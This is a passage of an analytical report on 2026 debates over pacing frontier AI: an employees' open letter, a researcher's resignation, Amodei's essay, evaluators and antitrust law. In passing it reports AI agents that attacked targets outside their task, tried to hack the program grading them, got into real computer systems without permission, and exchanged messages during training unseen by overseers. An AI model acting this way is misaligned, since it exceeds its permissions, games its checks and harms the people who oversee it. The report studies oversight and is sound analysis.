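| Google | 191 | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | not estimated | not estimated | not estimated |

These shares are rough. LinkedIn's figures depend on what its members write in their profiles, so they can include people who have left and miss people who never joined the site. They cover salespeople and recruiters as well as researchers. Google employs well over 100,000 people, so Trask's figure of 10,219 must refer to something close to Google DeepMind alone, but the signers include staff from other parts of the company, such as Google Cloud. The true share for DeepMind is therefore probably lower than 1.9%. Employees who didn't sign did not necessarily disagree with the letter, since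 many may not have seen it before it came out.

Senior people signed at much higher rates. They included Amodei and four other co-founders of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and chief research officer Mark Chen, Meta's chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google. Notebookcheck reported that later lists also included Ilya Sutskever and DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. The letter's website lists its best-known signers first, and neither Altman nor Hassabis was among them. Coxon and Chughtai signed before they resigned later in the year.

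Only one current employee of any AI company signed the 2024 letter on the right to warn by name. In 2026, three quarters of the signers gave their names. Signing had become much safer, at least at Anthropic, where the chief executive's name was on the same page. This makes each Anthropic signature weaker evidence of conviction than the anonymous ones in 2024 were. Meta's 62 signers may have needed more nerve. On the day the letter appeared, Zuckerberg complained that talk from rival labs was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

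OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter after it was published. OpenAI said AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that the company hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic connected the letter to its June paper on AI that builds itself. Neither endorsement committed the company to any changes. Meta declined to comment, and Google had not replied to CNN when the network published its story.

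OpenAI also signed a separate letter defending open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download and modify. Microsoft organized that letter, which was dated 24 July. Nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copies, so a pacing agreement would have to deal with such models before their release. A company could consistently support both letters if it published only models well behind the frontier, but OpenAI did not say this was its position.

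### Seventy comments

Signers could add a comment in a personal capacity, and 70 had done so by the end of the first day. A comment that gives several reasons appears in the table under each one. Giving a forecast date does not count as a complaint about speed, and simply wanting the option to slow down does not count as fear of improvising. A few comments are borderline, and another reader might classify two or three in each of the larger groups differently.

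| Reason | Comments |
|---|---|
| Progress is very fast, or may become too fast | 21 |
| Competition drives developers on or keeps them from slowing alone | 20 |
| Society, oversight or safety research is not ready | 18 |
| A government or a few companies may gain too much power, or rules may go too far | 4 |
| People would design the tools badly if they had to do it during a crisis | 3 |
| None of these | 28 |

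Speed and competition often came up together, with 11 people mentioning both. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote that safety teams have to sprint to head off new risks every few months, and that they will eventually face problems that need more time. Jon Wolverton, an engineer at Google, thought competition made all the labs do as little as possible about catastrophic risks, even though most of the industry's leaders believed things could go terribly wrong.

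Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google wrote that researchers can test whether an AI system behaves well, but not whether it will keep behaving well when it matters. More time would help only if someone can invent such a test. Zachary Kenton, who leads a Google team working on how people can oversee advanced AI, was more hopeful and called oversight a tractable problem that needs more research.

Several signers had doubts about what they were asking for. Danny Sawyer, a research scientist at Google, thought any attempt to pace AI would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed because governments might attempt it anyway, and he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction. Joshua Achiam, who had objected to the 2024 letter on the right to warn, did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not be "expansive or excessive". Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his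 endorsement conflicted because he was deeply wary of how any government might use such powerful technology. An anonymous signer at Meta thought people had exaggerated the hacking skills of frontier models, but feared that models with mediocre skills could attack poorly defended hospitals around the clock.

The 28 comments outside these groups are mostly short appeals, such as Teddy Lee's remark that seat belts and speed limits save lives. Among the rest, Ullas Gargi of Meta took hope from the treaty that protected the ozone layer, and Michael Thiessen of Google wrote that China had shown interest in working together on safety. People who comment probably feel more strongly than the other signers, so the table is a poor guide to what all 1,134 believed. Few commenters expressed Song's worry about designing the tools in an emergency, although it is the best argument for the signers' request.

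### Thresholds and common knowledge

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, signed because the letter "helps establish common knowledge" that the labs may need to coordinate. The list of signatures can do this because it is public. An engineer who reads it knows that her colleagues can read it too, and that they know she can. If she were instead emailed the results of a private poll, she would learn how many colleagues wanted the option to slow down, but not whether they had also seen the results.

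The number of people who join can depend heavily on small details. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed this in 1978 with a model of how riots start. Each person in the model has a threshold, the number of others who must join before that person will. Suppose there are 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts alone. The person with threshold 1 joins next, which makes two participants, enough for the person with threshold 2 to join. This continues until all 100 have joined.

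If one person's threshold rose from 1 to 2 and the rest stayed the same, the first person would still start, but nobody would follow because everyone else would need to see at least two participants. The average threshold would rise only from 49.5 to 49.51, yet the riot would shrink from 100 people to one. A lack of open support is therefore weak evidence of how many people would join if a few others went first.

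The model plausibly explains how people came to sign. An engineer may be willing to sign publicly once fifty colleagues have, and more willing once her chief scientist has. The organizers also let people sign anonymously, so cautious employees could add to the visible total. But the list already had more than 1,100 signatures on its first day, so most of the recruiting happened while the letter was circulating privately. The public list then grew by about 190 signatures in five days. Some of these later signers may have been waiting for colleagues to sign first, while others may have only just heard of the letter.

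The model is harder to apply to the slowdown itself. If five labs will each slow down only after the other four have, no lab has a threshold of 0, so none slows down, even if all five would prefer to do so together. Publishing their preferences does not solve this, because they need a way to commit at the same time and check that the others have kept their word. The tools in the letter are meant to provide one.

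Even that assumes each lab would rather slow down with the others than race ahead while they wait. Axios described the labs' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by continuing, no matter what the others do. In that case, learning that a rival's staff are frightened wouldn't change a lab's decision, and a slowdown would last only if an outside authority could penalize labs that kept going. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, denied that the labs were in a prisoner's dilemma. He thought the danger after the Hugging Face attack was great enough that nobody at a frontier lab had good reason to keep making models more capable. Anyone who stopped would make it easier for others to stop. In Granovetter's terms, Irving was arguing that at least one lab's threshold should now be 0, meaning it should stop even if no other lab has.

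Most of the signers did not claim this, and they may not be able to decide it, since directors and investors control the companies. A reader of Mowshowitz's post argued that employee letters work when they pressure management, as OpenAI's staff did by demanding Altman's return in 2023. The reader added that physicists who signed letters against nuclear weapons had little political influence. Another reader, who sometimes briefs policymakers, replied that officials know they are not experts and that such letters give them cover to act.

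### Soares's objection

Nate Soares wrote that the letter was "decent by the standards of 2024" but understated the danger. He said experts disagree over whether AI has a 2% to 20% chance of destroying civilization or a chance above 90%. He argued that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, the authorities would close it immediately, and the engineers would look bad if they began a joint statement by saying that the bridge could greatly improve commutes.

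Soares also objected to the phrase "to realize AI's potential", arguing that AI has the potential to kill everyone. He thought the references to security measures and oversight would reassure readers that ordinary precautions can solve the problem. He expects such precautions to be futile against machines that have begun to improve themselves. He would have written that society may need the option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". But he praised the signers for saying clearly that automated research may be close and for openly asking for help.

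The bridge comparison shows how mild the opening sentence is, but it is less useful for deciding what to do. Engineers can calculate the load on a bridge, while the figures for AI are opinions. Anyone who slows AI development also has to worry that others will continue, a problem a town does not face when it closes a bridge.

Mowshowitz preferred Soares's sentence to the one in the letter. He still defended the letter, both for the sake of signatures and because security measures are necessary even if they are not enough. The signers held very different views of the danger. Drake Thomas of Anthropic put the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at roughly 40%, though he said his numbers changed from day to day. Nate Kratzer of Meta thought good outcomes were most likely.

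The earlier letters suggest that Soares and Mowshowitz are each partly right. The chief executives who signed the 2023 sentence on extinction but not the 2025 call for a prohibition seem to have objected more to the demand than to the blunt language. The organizers could probably have been more candid about the danger and kept most of the senior signatories, as long as they asked for nothing stronger.

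### Who would control the pace

Some accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible, saw the letter as a step towards "international tyranny", in Mowshowitz's summary. Ball had made a similar objection to the 2025 petition, arguing that a worldwide authority over AI could favour its friends or keep forbidding things long after the danger had passed. Supporters of the letter shared some of this fear. Vie McCoy of OpenAI signed, but promised to resist a permanent pause and a "bureaucratic hell of endless unachievable gates".

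The policy analyst Samuel Hammond answered that an uncontrolled acceleration could also destroy freedom, because it might give one company overwhelming power or spread weapons of mass destruction. He pointed out that no law forbids a company from letting AI improve itself indefinitely and releasing the result. He expected that once companies had fully automated AI research, AI would advance at least as much each day as it recently had in three to six months.

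Hammond supported this with a straight line fitted to the dates of past releases, which implied a new frontier model about every day by January 2027. That is weak evidence, because the line would soon give negative intervals between releases, and Hammond himself doubted that daily releases made sense. But his reply holds even if releases speed up much less than that. If AI research speeds up enough to put one company permanently ahead of its rivals and of governments, then leaving the research alone also puts someone in charge.

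People who expect slower progress can reasonably reject this, because they think the authority would have frightening powers and no useful task. Mowshowitz thought that sincere disagreements over the letter mostly come down to forecasts of how fast AI will progress. That seems right, though Drago and Krisciunas show that someone can take fast progress seriously and still distrust whoever would have the power to slow it. Ball's narrower plan might meet some of their concerns. He thought an agreement could begin with only the United States and China.

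The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American labs slowed down. The signers asked for an international effort because they think nobody should have to slow down alone. But the four companies with the most signers are all American, and the letter gives no evidence of what Chinese developers or their government would accept.

Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote of the signers, "It is their company. They could just stop." Most of them could not, since an engineer cannot halt a training run. His claim is closer to the truth for Amodei and the chief scientists, who would lose ground to rivals but could still do a great deal without the US government. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, estimated that about 20 of more than 1,000 people at the company worked on aligning and controlling AI that improves itself. He said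 that OpenAI had long discussed moving many more researchers to this work but had not done it. OpenAI could make that change without a treaty or a competitor's consent.

### Antitrust law

Companies that agree to slow down together may be breaking the law. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade, and Felstead warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that it might prevent the pause Anthropic had proposed in June. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal regardless of their purpose. Lawfare explains that courts judge most others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm, and it calls coordinated pausing a hard case.

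If five labs agreed not to train larger models for 90 days, customers would wait longer for better products, and a court might see a cartel that limits supply. The labs would answer that they were protecting the public, but this may not be a defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The court held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and that a defendant cannot justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself is dangerous, which is very close to what the signers believe about AI.

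The uncertainty may discourage even lawful cooperation. According to Just Security, employees of leading developers often say off the record that antitrust worries among their companies' lawyers are a central reason the labs do not cooperate more on security. Geoff Penington of OpenAI and Stephanie Chan of Google, who both signed the letter, also mentioned antitrust as an obstacle.

A lab can still slow down on its own and hope that others follow. Companies do not break the law merely by matching one another's behaviour without an agreement. But a rival could resume training without warning, and labs that asked one another for assurances would risk making an agreement that the law forbids.

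A firmer answer requires the government, which helps explain why the signers wrote to Washington. Hammond suggested using section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the US government approve a voluntary agreement among companies and give them a defence against antitrust claims for carrying it out. The labs could then share safety methods, pay for independent testing, report incidents to one another and agree on when to delay a model. The agreement would protect the companies that joined but could not force xAI to join. Hammond left the question of China until the American labs had agreed among themselves.

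## September 2026: a resignation reaches Congress and a chief executive calls for slower progress

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and announced it that evening on X. He had spent three years on pretraining, mostly at OpenAI, and had signed the July letter. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'* reproduces his thread. Coxon began by accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to self-improving superintelligence, then made six points.

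1. AI systems will soon be superhuman. They will be able to hack anything, transform any field overnight and acquire real power, and progress is not slowing.
2. The people building AI sincerely believe that it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.
3. They keep building it anyway. At OpenAI, many have not absorbed what is at stake. At Anthropic they have, but they think nobody else will act responsibly, so they must get there first.
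4. A private company should not take this gamble. Anyone who tries to solve alignment in a hurry should be extraordinarily confident that no better course exists.
5. The Hugging Face attack has made a pacing agreement among American labs more feasible. Preventing a global race may take costlier measures, such as a temporary ban on improving capabilities.
6. Researchers at the labs should think about what the next few years will be like, and call for different conditions instead of carrying on because "it's happening anyway".

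Coxon gave no inside evidence for his forecast of superhuman systems. His claim about what his colleagues believe is easier to check, because they can confirm or deny it. His explanation of why they keep building is plausible for Anthropic, whose staff may well be right that their company is more careful than its rivals. But a careful company that races also makes its rivals hurry, so its staff cannot assume that joining reduces the danger overall.

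The objection to private companies deciding alone doesn't depend on how likely a catastrophe is. Someone who trusted Anthropic's engineers completely could still think the public should decide whether to take the risk. Coxon thought both companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, but he did not call it fake, as *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out. His proposed temporary ban went well beyond the July letter, which asked only for the means to slow down.

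Coxon told the Wall Street Journal that he had moved to Anthropic earlier that year because of its reputation for safety, and had found its efforts sincere. He had since concluded that no company could responsibly build AI that outperforms people at a wide range of tasks unless governments intervened or the industry slowed down together. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek account of the interview, adds that he thought things could be out of control by the end of 2027. The end-of-decade date refers to what might follow that loss of control.

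He left before his Anthropic shares had vested and said he was leaving the industry altogether. If he had waited, by one account for only two more months, he could have had shares in a company about to go public. RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026) was therefore wrong to conclude that he had "no financial skin in the game" at Anthropic. He kept his equity in OpenAI, which would probably lose value if governments did what he wanted.

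### Colleagues who agreed

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote within hours that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". Two other safety researchers at the company, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also supported Coxon's account. Benton called it "broadly accurate", according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

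Hubinger thought the risk from present models was low, as Anthropic had said in its latest risk report. But he feared superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, which he said was happening faster than the company had expected. Using Claude every day without trouble is therefore little evidence against his view. If the gains from using AI to develop AI levelled off, as Nicholas Joseph thought they might, most of the danger Hubinger described would recede.

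Hubinger's agreement with Coxon was looser than it sounded, because Coxon wrote about the end of the decade, just over four years away, and Hubinger about the next ten years. If the risk is spread evenly, a 10% chance over ten years is about 4% by the end of 2030. Hubinger gave 10% as a minimum and did not say how the risk was distributed over the ten years, but his figure does not show that he thought extinction by 2030 was likely.

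His estimate is also a personal judgment that nobody can derive from a test result. It is still valuable as testimony, because the person in charge of the work at Anthropic said publicly that the company had no solution, an admission that could easily embarrass a business about to sell shares. But three colleagues are too few to show how common the belief is, and people who work on safety are probably more worried than the engineers who sell Claude to banks.

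### Challenges to Coxon's account

Critics on the political right accused Coxon of being a plant whose resignation had been arranged to frighten lawmakers into regulating AI. Coxon said his beliefs were his own, and The Washington Post reported that the critics had "little evidence". Althouse (2026), in *I’m real and these are my real beliefs*, took that phrase as a concession that they had some.

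Some of the challenges concern Coxon's past. Bolt (2026), in *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher*, questioned whether he had been at Anthropic for even two months, while RedState put it at about four. Bolt also brought up a 2022 scholarship but conceded that none of this disproved Coxon's claims about AI. Ben Goertzel, who has worked on AGI for decades, argued in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026) that Coxon had belonged to an organized movement worried about AI before he joined either company. Goertzel also called Coxon's fear heartfelt and his technical ability real.

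If Goertzel is right, the resignation is weaker evidence, because an engineer who was already frightened when he arrived may have seen nothing new, while one who became frightened on the job has presumably seen something that changed his mind. But Coxon's description of his colleagues' beliefs depended on working among them, and Hubinger confirmed it.

The evidence that the publicity was organized is better. Pirate Wires obtained an email of 9 September in which DEY. Ideas + Influence, a communications firm that represents Yudkowsky and works with MIRI, tried to book Coxon for an interview. Two people with direct knowledge told Pirate Wires that the firm was working with Coxon. On the same day, Bret Baier of Fox News asked Coxon whether he had worked with any third parties on "this whistleblowing and coming out", and he replied, "Not at all." He later told the Washington Post that he had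 not worked with any organization before he posted, but had gathered about ten people in a group chat to help spread the thread.

If the email and the two sources are accurate, Coxon's answer to Baier was misleading. Neither he nor the firm answered Pirate Wires' questions, so the public has only one side. Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* notes that the investigation did not show that he made up his warnings. People who expose themselves to this much attention often get professional help, and he could have said so.

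amuseonx, in *Follow the Power*, a partisan newsletter, adds details about timing. The Wall Street Journal published its story 18 minutes before Coxon's first post. Staff of three AI policy groups, including Kokotajlo, shared the thread within a quarter of an hour. The investor Jaan Tallinn had helped fund some of these groups and had also led an early investment in Anthropic. The newsletter admits that no document shows him directing a post. Kokotajlo would have had every reason to share the thread quickly on his own account, since he had made much the same argument for two years.

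David Sacks, the White House adviser who had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering in 2025, objected that the press had treated Coxon's forecast as a disclosure. Coxon had produced no memo or data and had revealed no hidden incident. When *Wired* asked whether Anthropic was cutting corners, he answered, "No, not yet."

Sacks was right about this, and the answer to *Wired* is hard to reconcile with Coxon's statement that neither company was acting responsibly. Coxon could do so by saying that the race itself is irresponsible, however carefully each company runs it, but outsiders can judge that policy argument as well as he can. The Blaze's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) asked him to name the decisions that had endangered people and the safeguards that would have helped. His duty of confidentiality might have kept him from answering fully, but "not yet" suggests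 that he had no hidden scandal to report.

### A hundred million views

Lichtenberg compared the thread's audience with those of two earlier resignation posts.

| Resignation | Date | Views on X |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | February 2026 | about 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | September 2026 | over 100 million within days |

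Coxon's count was at least 16 times Leike's and roughly 100 times Sharma's, and it later passed 170 million. Seniority evidently did not decide who got the attention, since Leike and Sharma had both led safety teams, while Coxon was a fairly junior researcher who had recently arrived.

X counts a view when a post appears on someone's screen. The same person can produce several views, and many people scroll past without reading. Huamani (2026) reported in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, an Associated Press article, that the posts had reached more than 100 million people, but view counts cannot establish this. They also do not distinguish readers who agreed from those who shared the thread to mock it. X's software decides how often to show a post, so the figures reflect the platform's choices in different years as well as the public's interest.

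### Why this warning spread

The summer's incidents are one possible explanation. Unlike Leike and Sharma, who had warned about things that might happen, Coxon could refer to an attack that already had. About a week after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic disclosed that its models had also got into real computer systems without permission. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack came out less than two weeks before Coxon resigned.

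These incidents made Coxon's warning more believable, but they can't fully explain why politicians reacted to it so quickly. The July letter came only a week after OpenAI's disclosure and had far more senior signatories, but Lichtenberg found that politicians reacted to it more slowly. The letter's careful wording about technical and governance tools is also harder to repeat than a young man's statement that his colleagues think they might kill everyone.

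Lichtenberg's own explanation is hostility to data centres. Public opinion on them was split into roughly equal thirds until February and March 2026, when a majority turned against them. By September, 64% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey said it was not good to build them rapidly, and 77% worried about higher electricity prices. In two other polls, at least 71% opposed having one near their home. The governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had both welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict construction.

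People who already resent AI companies are probably quicker to believe the worst of them, which helps explain why politicians of both parties felt safe repeating the warning. Resentment is a less convincing explanation for the number of views. Sharma's letter and Shumer's essay about jobs both appeared on 9 February, so public feeling about data centres was the same for both, yet Shumer's essay drew tens of millions of views and Sharma's letter about one million. Most of that difference came from the texts themselves or the accounts that shared them. Higher electricity bills are also a poor reason to believe warnings of extinction, and none of these polls included a question about extinction.

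The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described a less rational process, which they called an availability cascade. People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. When many people talk about a danger, it comes to mind more easily and seems more likely, so still more people talk about it. Some may hide their doubts because scepticism has become unpopular. Kuran and Sunstein called activists who try to start such a cascade "availability entrepreneurs". People who arrange in a group chat to spread a post, and a firm that books interviews, would fit this description.

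A simple model of a related process, the information cascade, shows how widespread agreement can rest on very little evidence. Suppose a danger is equally likely to be real or false, and each person forms a private impression that is right two times out of three. People state their opinions in turn. If someone has equal evidence on both sides, she follows her own impression.

Suppose the first two people both say the danger is real. The third person privately doubts it, but their two impressions outweigh her one, so she sensibly agrees with them. The fourth person learns nothing from her agreement and faces the same choice, as does everyone after him. A thousand people may end up agreeing based on two impressions. The chance that both impressions were wrong is 1/9, and the chance that both were right is 4/9, so when the first two people agree, the crowd is wrong one time in five. If all thousand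 had reported their private impressions, the majority would almost certainly have been right.

Most people who shared Coxon's thread had no private evidence about superintelligence, so the number of people sharing it adds almost nothing to the case for his claims. Hubinger, Marks and Benton had evidence of their own, so their three replies support his claims more than the view count does. But they work in the same building and read the same reports, so their opinions were hardly independent.

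Lichtenberg points out that a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, and concludes that Coxon's audience does not make him more credible than Sharma or Hinton. The three explanations are compatible. The incidents gave the thread its example, resentment made the public receptive, and organized sharing probably helped it spread early on. Nobody has measured how much each contributed, and one post is too small a sample to separate their effects.

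### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published the weekend after Coxon's thread, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. In January he had called substantial slowing untenable. He gave two reasons for changing his mind.

One of his concerns was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He thought that using AI this way could produce systems faster than people could learn to understand and control them, and that companies should pursue it "very carefully, if at all". Outsiders have to rely largely on the companies' own accounts of how much AI speeds up their research.

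The other was the Hugging Face attack. Amodei described the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective" that attacked targets unrelated to its task, sacrificed members for the group and tried to hack the program grading it. The damage was small, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

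Anyone can check this forecast between March and September 2027. It assumes that the agents' abilities grow while their behaviour and the internet's defences stay much the same. Amodei evidently hoped to make that assumption false, since he urged every lab to act as if the attack had happened to it. If no such botnet appears, his supporters can credit the precautions and his critics can say he exaggerated.

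He proposed three steps, which companies and governments don't have to take strictly in order. The first is to give outside evaluators ongoing access to each frontier company, similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess how it trains models as well as the finished products. Anthropic immediately committed to this and asked governments to require it of the other companies.

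In practice, this step has to come early, because otherwise a company could promise to slow down and continue in private. An evaluator who worked at OpenAI every day might have seen the agents exchanging messages during training, while one who visited only to test the finished model would not have.

In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance without checks. Amodei acknowledged that some of this would need government help. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes this as a request for an antitrust waiver. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. Antitrust law is a real obstacle, but a loosely worded waiver could also protect agreements on prices or hiring.

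The third step is to coordinate with authoritarian governments, above all China's, as far as they will cooperate. The New Indian Express reports that Amodei set out four levels, rising from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. One level is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which he modeled on the SALT agreements that limited American and Soviet nuclear missiles.

The newspaper objects that nobody can measure a rate of self-improvement from outside the way satellites could count missiles. A data centre that trains a new model looks much like one that answers users' questions. Negotiators of the 1963 test ban faced the same difficulty and left out underground nuclear tests because they could not reliably detect them from a distance. Evaluators inside the companies would solve much of this problem in the United States, but China would have to admit inspectors too,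 and Amodei gave no reason to expect that it would.

Amodei also wanted America to slow down and to widen its lead through tighter chip controls. The New Indian Express compared this proposal with a preprint from the Belgian university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, which models a race between a leader and a laggard. The results depend on the gap between them, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control and whether the prize exists at all. In one outcome, called Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. The newspaper thought chip controls were the wrong way to prepare for this outcome. In the model, the laggard stops sprinting when it comes to expect more harm from a catastrophe, and cutting its chip supply does not raise that expectation.

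If the model is right, evidence about incidents is worth sharing with Beijing even when trust is low. The newspaper counted three paragraphs on chips in Amodei's essay and one sentence on sharing such evidence. Chip controls could still slow the sprint, which would help if the American pause were short. But they also give Chinese officials a reason to suspect the whole proposal. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI and preserve American dominance.

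### What extra time was for in 2023

Amodei wrote that slowing AI had made little sense when people proposed it in 2023, because they could not say how they would use the time. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or engage in serious deception. He compared studying their alignment to learning about human psychology from bacteria. He called current models a gold mine of insight by comparison, and thought that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

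He is largely right about laboratory research. Studying why a swarm of agents attacks its grader requires agents that do so, and nobody had them in 2023. Methods developed for a chatbot might also have been useless for later agents, as Ng would have predicted.

But the pause letter did propose uses for the time, including shared safety rules, regulators, auditors and a way to track large computing facilities. None of this requires a model that can deceive people. Amodei's plan in 2026 depended on similar things that still did not exist, including evaluators with secure access, legal permission for rivals to coordinate and a verification method that China might accept. The antitrust problem was much the same in 2023, and lawyers could have spent three years working on it.

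A delay in 2023 would also have had a different effect from a delay in 2026. If the labs had stopped for six months and then continued at their old speed, every later model would have arrived six months later. Legislators and diplomats would have had six more months before the Hugging Face attack, but alignment researchers would have had no more time with the most informative models. Researchers get that time only if the labs slow down once such models exist. Amodei judged the 2023 proposal by its benefit to researchers, and his verdict is much weaker if one also counts the extra time for governments.

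A six-month pause would not have given governments enough time to prepare either. If a government needs six years, one that began in 2023 would have been halfway through by 2026, with or without a pause. Governments could have trained inspectors and negotiated exemptions while the labs kept working at full speed. Some of that work would have been misdirected, as Collingridge warned, because inspectors trained to test chatbots would have had to learn about agents. But the right to enter a company and see its training records would still have been useful.

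Amodei can therefore reject the pause proposed in 2023 without contradicting himself. But his argument does not excuse how little governments and companies had prepared by 2026, nor does it justify waiting for even better models before preparing.

### Karpf and the evaluators

Dave Karpf, a scholar of politics and media at George Washington University, believed that Amodei was sincere. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argued that Amodei's concern came second to his commercial ambitions, because he was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market flotation. Karpf also thought that the proposals all benefited Anthropic, that the company could revise them whenever they became inconvenient, and that the industry could not police itself.

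Karpf concentrated on the evaluators, whom Amodei had compared to the supervisors who work inside some banks. He replied that banks admit supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines, whereas Anthropic could tell its evaluators to leave. He quoted the writer SE Gyges, who argued that METR, Amodei's example of an evaluator, had too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it had.

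Pay is another difficulty. Karpf had seen Anthropic advertise junior posts at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator who does similar work alongside Anthropic's staff for a fifth of that will eventually apply for a job there, and may be reluctant to annoy a future employer. If the company's own funders match her pay to its engineers', she depends on the people she is supposed to check. Karpf compared this to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the books of the energy company Enron before it collapsed in 2001. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* says that Anthropic has since hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, which, if true, makes the comparison closer.

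Karpf was less fair when he wrote that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself. Amodei asked governments to require evaluators at every frontier company, and in a passage that The American Conservative quotes, he called regulation of all American frontier companies the most effective way to pace AI. But in September there was only a voluntary promise, and Karpf's criticism of it holds.

Legislators could fix much of what he complained about. National banks in the United States pay fees that fund their main federal supervisor, so industry funding does not by itself ruin supervision. A bank cannot choose its examiners, cut their pay or remove them. A law could give AI evaluators the same protection and make them wait a year or two before joining a company they had inspected. Until then, the evaluators' presence should reassure the public mainly that an outsider might notice a serious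 incident and speak up.

### Allies and dissenters

Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed Amodei's essay within two days. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman also promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators. Anthropic had taken this step first and OpenAI followed, roughly as Geoffrey Irving had expected restraint to spread. But a lab loses little by admitting evaluators, and none of these endorsements showed that a company would hold back a profitable model while its rivals sold theirs.

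Mark Zuckerberg disagreed, as did Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips that AI developers use. Both favoured safeguards that would let development continue. Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported. He implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

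Zuckerberg's example shows that one company can wait without a treaty. But Meta was behind Anthropic and OpenAI, so it lost less by waiting than a leader would, and a company that can wait a few weeks may not be able to wait a year. His approach would work if safety problems stayed small enough to fix one model at a time, but Amodei no longer believed they would.

Amodei and Altman took their warnings to the UN Security Council on 23 September, the Associated Press reported. The council can impose sanctions, but five countries, including the United States and China, can veto any decision, so the briefing could inform governments without making a binding limit much more likely. On 28 September Hinton, Bengio, Pachocki of OpenAI, Clark of Anthropic and others published a joint paper. The paper is harder to dismiss as a corporate campaign because Hinton and Bengio, unlike Pachocki and Clark,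 did not work for companies that stood to gain or lose from regulation.

### Congress and the White House

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, a Republican who had generally opposed restrictions on AI, called the risk "scary as hell" within about two days of Coxon's thread. Senator Bernie Sanders cited Coxon in a letter inviting senators to a private briefing on AI's dangers. Hinton briefed members of Congress the same month.

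Lichtenberg considered the response more immediate and bipartisan than the response to any earlier warning, but it still consisted mostly of statements. Cruz's remark that he was frightened did not commit him to supporting a law. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced a week before Coxon resigned that they would introduce a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until Congress had set up a regulator. Coxon gave them a witness to quote in support of a proposal they had already made.

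President Trump dismissed fear of AI as a "hoax" within three days of Amodei's essay. He said that "whoever wins AI wins" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. CBS News reported that he said on 26 September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

One answer to his question is regulatory capture, which the economist George Stigler described in 1971. The American Conservative applied this reasoning to Amodei and predicted that pacing would create a cartel of established companies. Trump and the magazine both opposed the proposal, but they can't both be right about its effects, because the same rules could not both bankrupt Anthropic and enrich it. A rule that delayed every frontier model would probably reduce the leading labs' sales at first, but might protect them later if new companies could not afford to comply.

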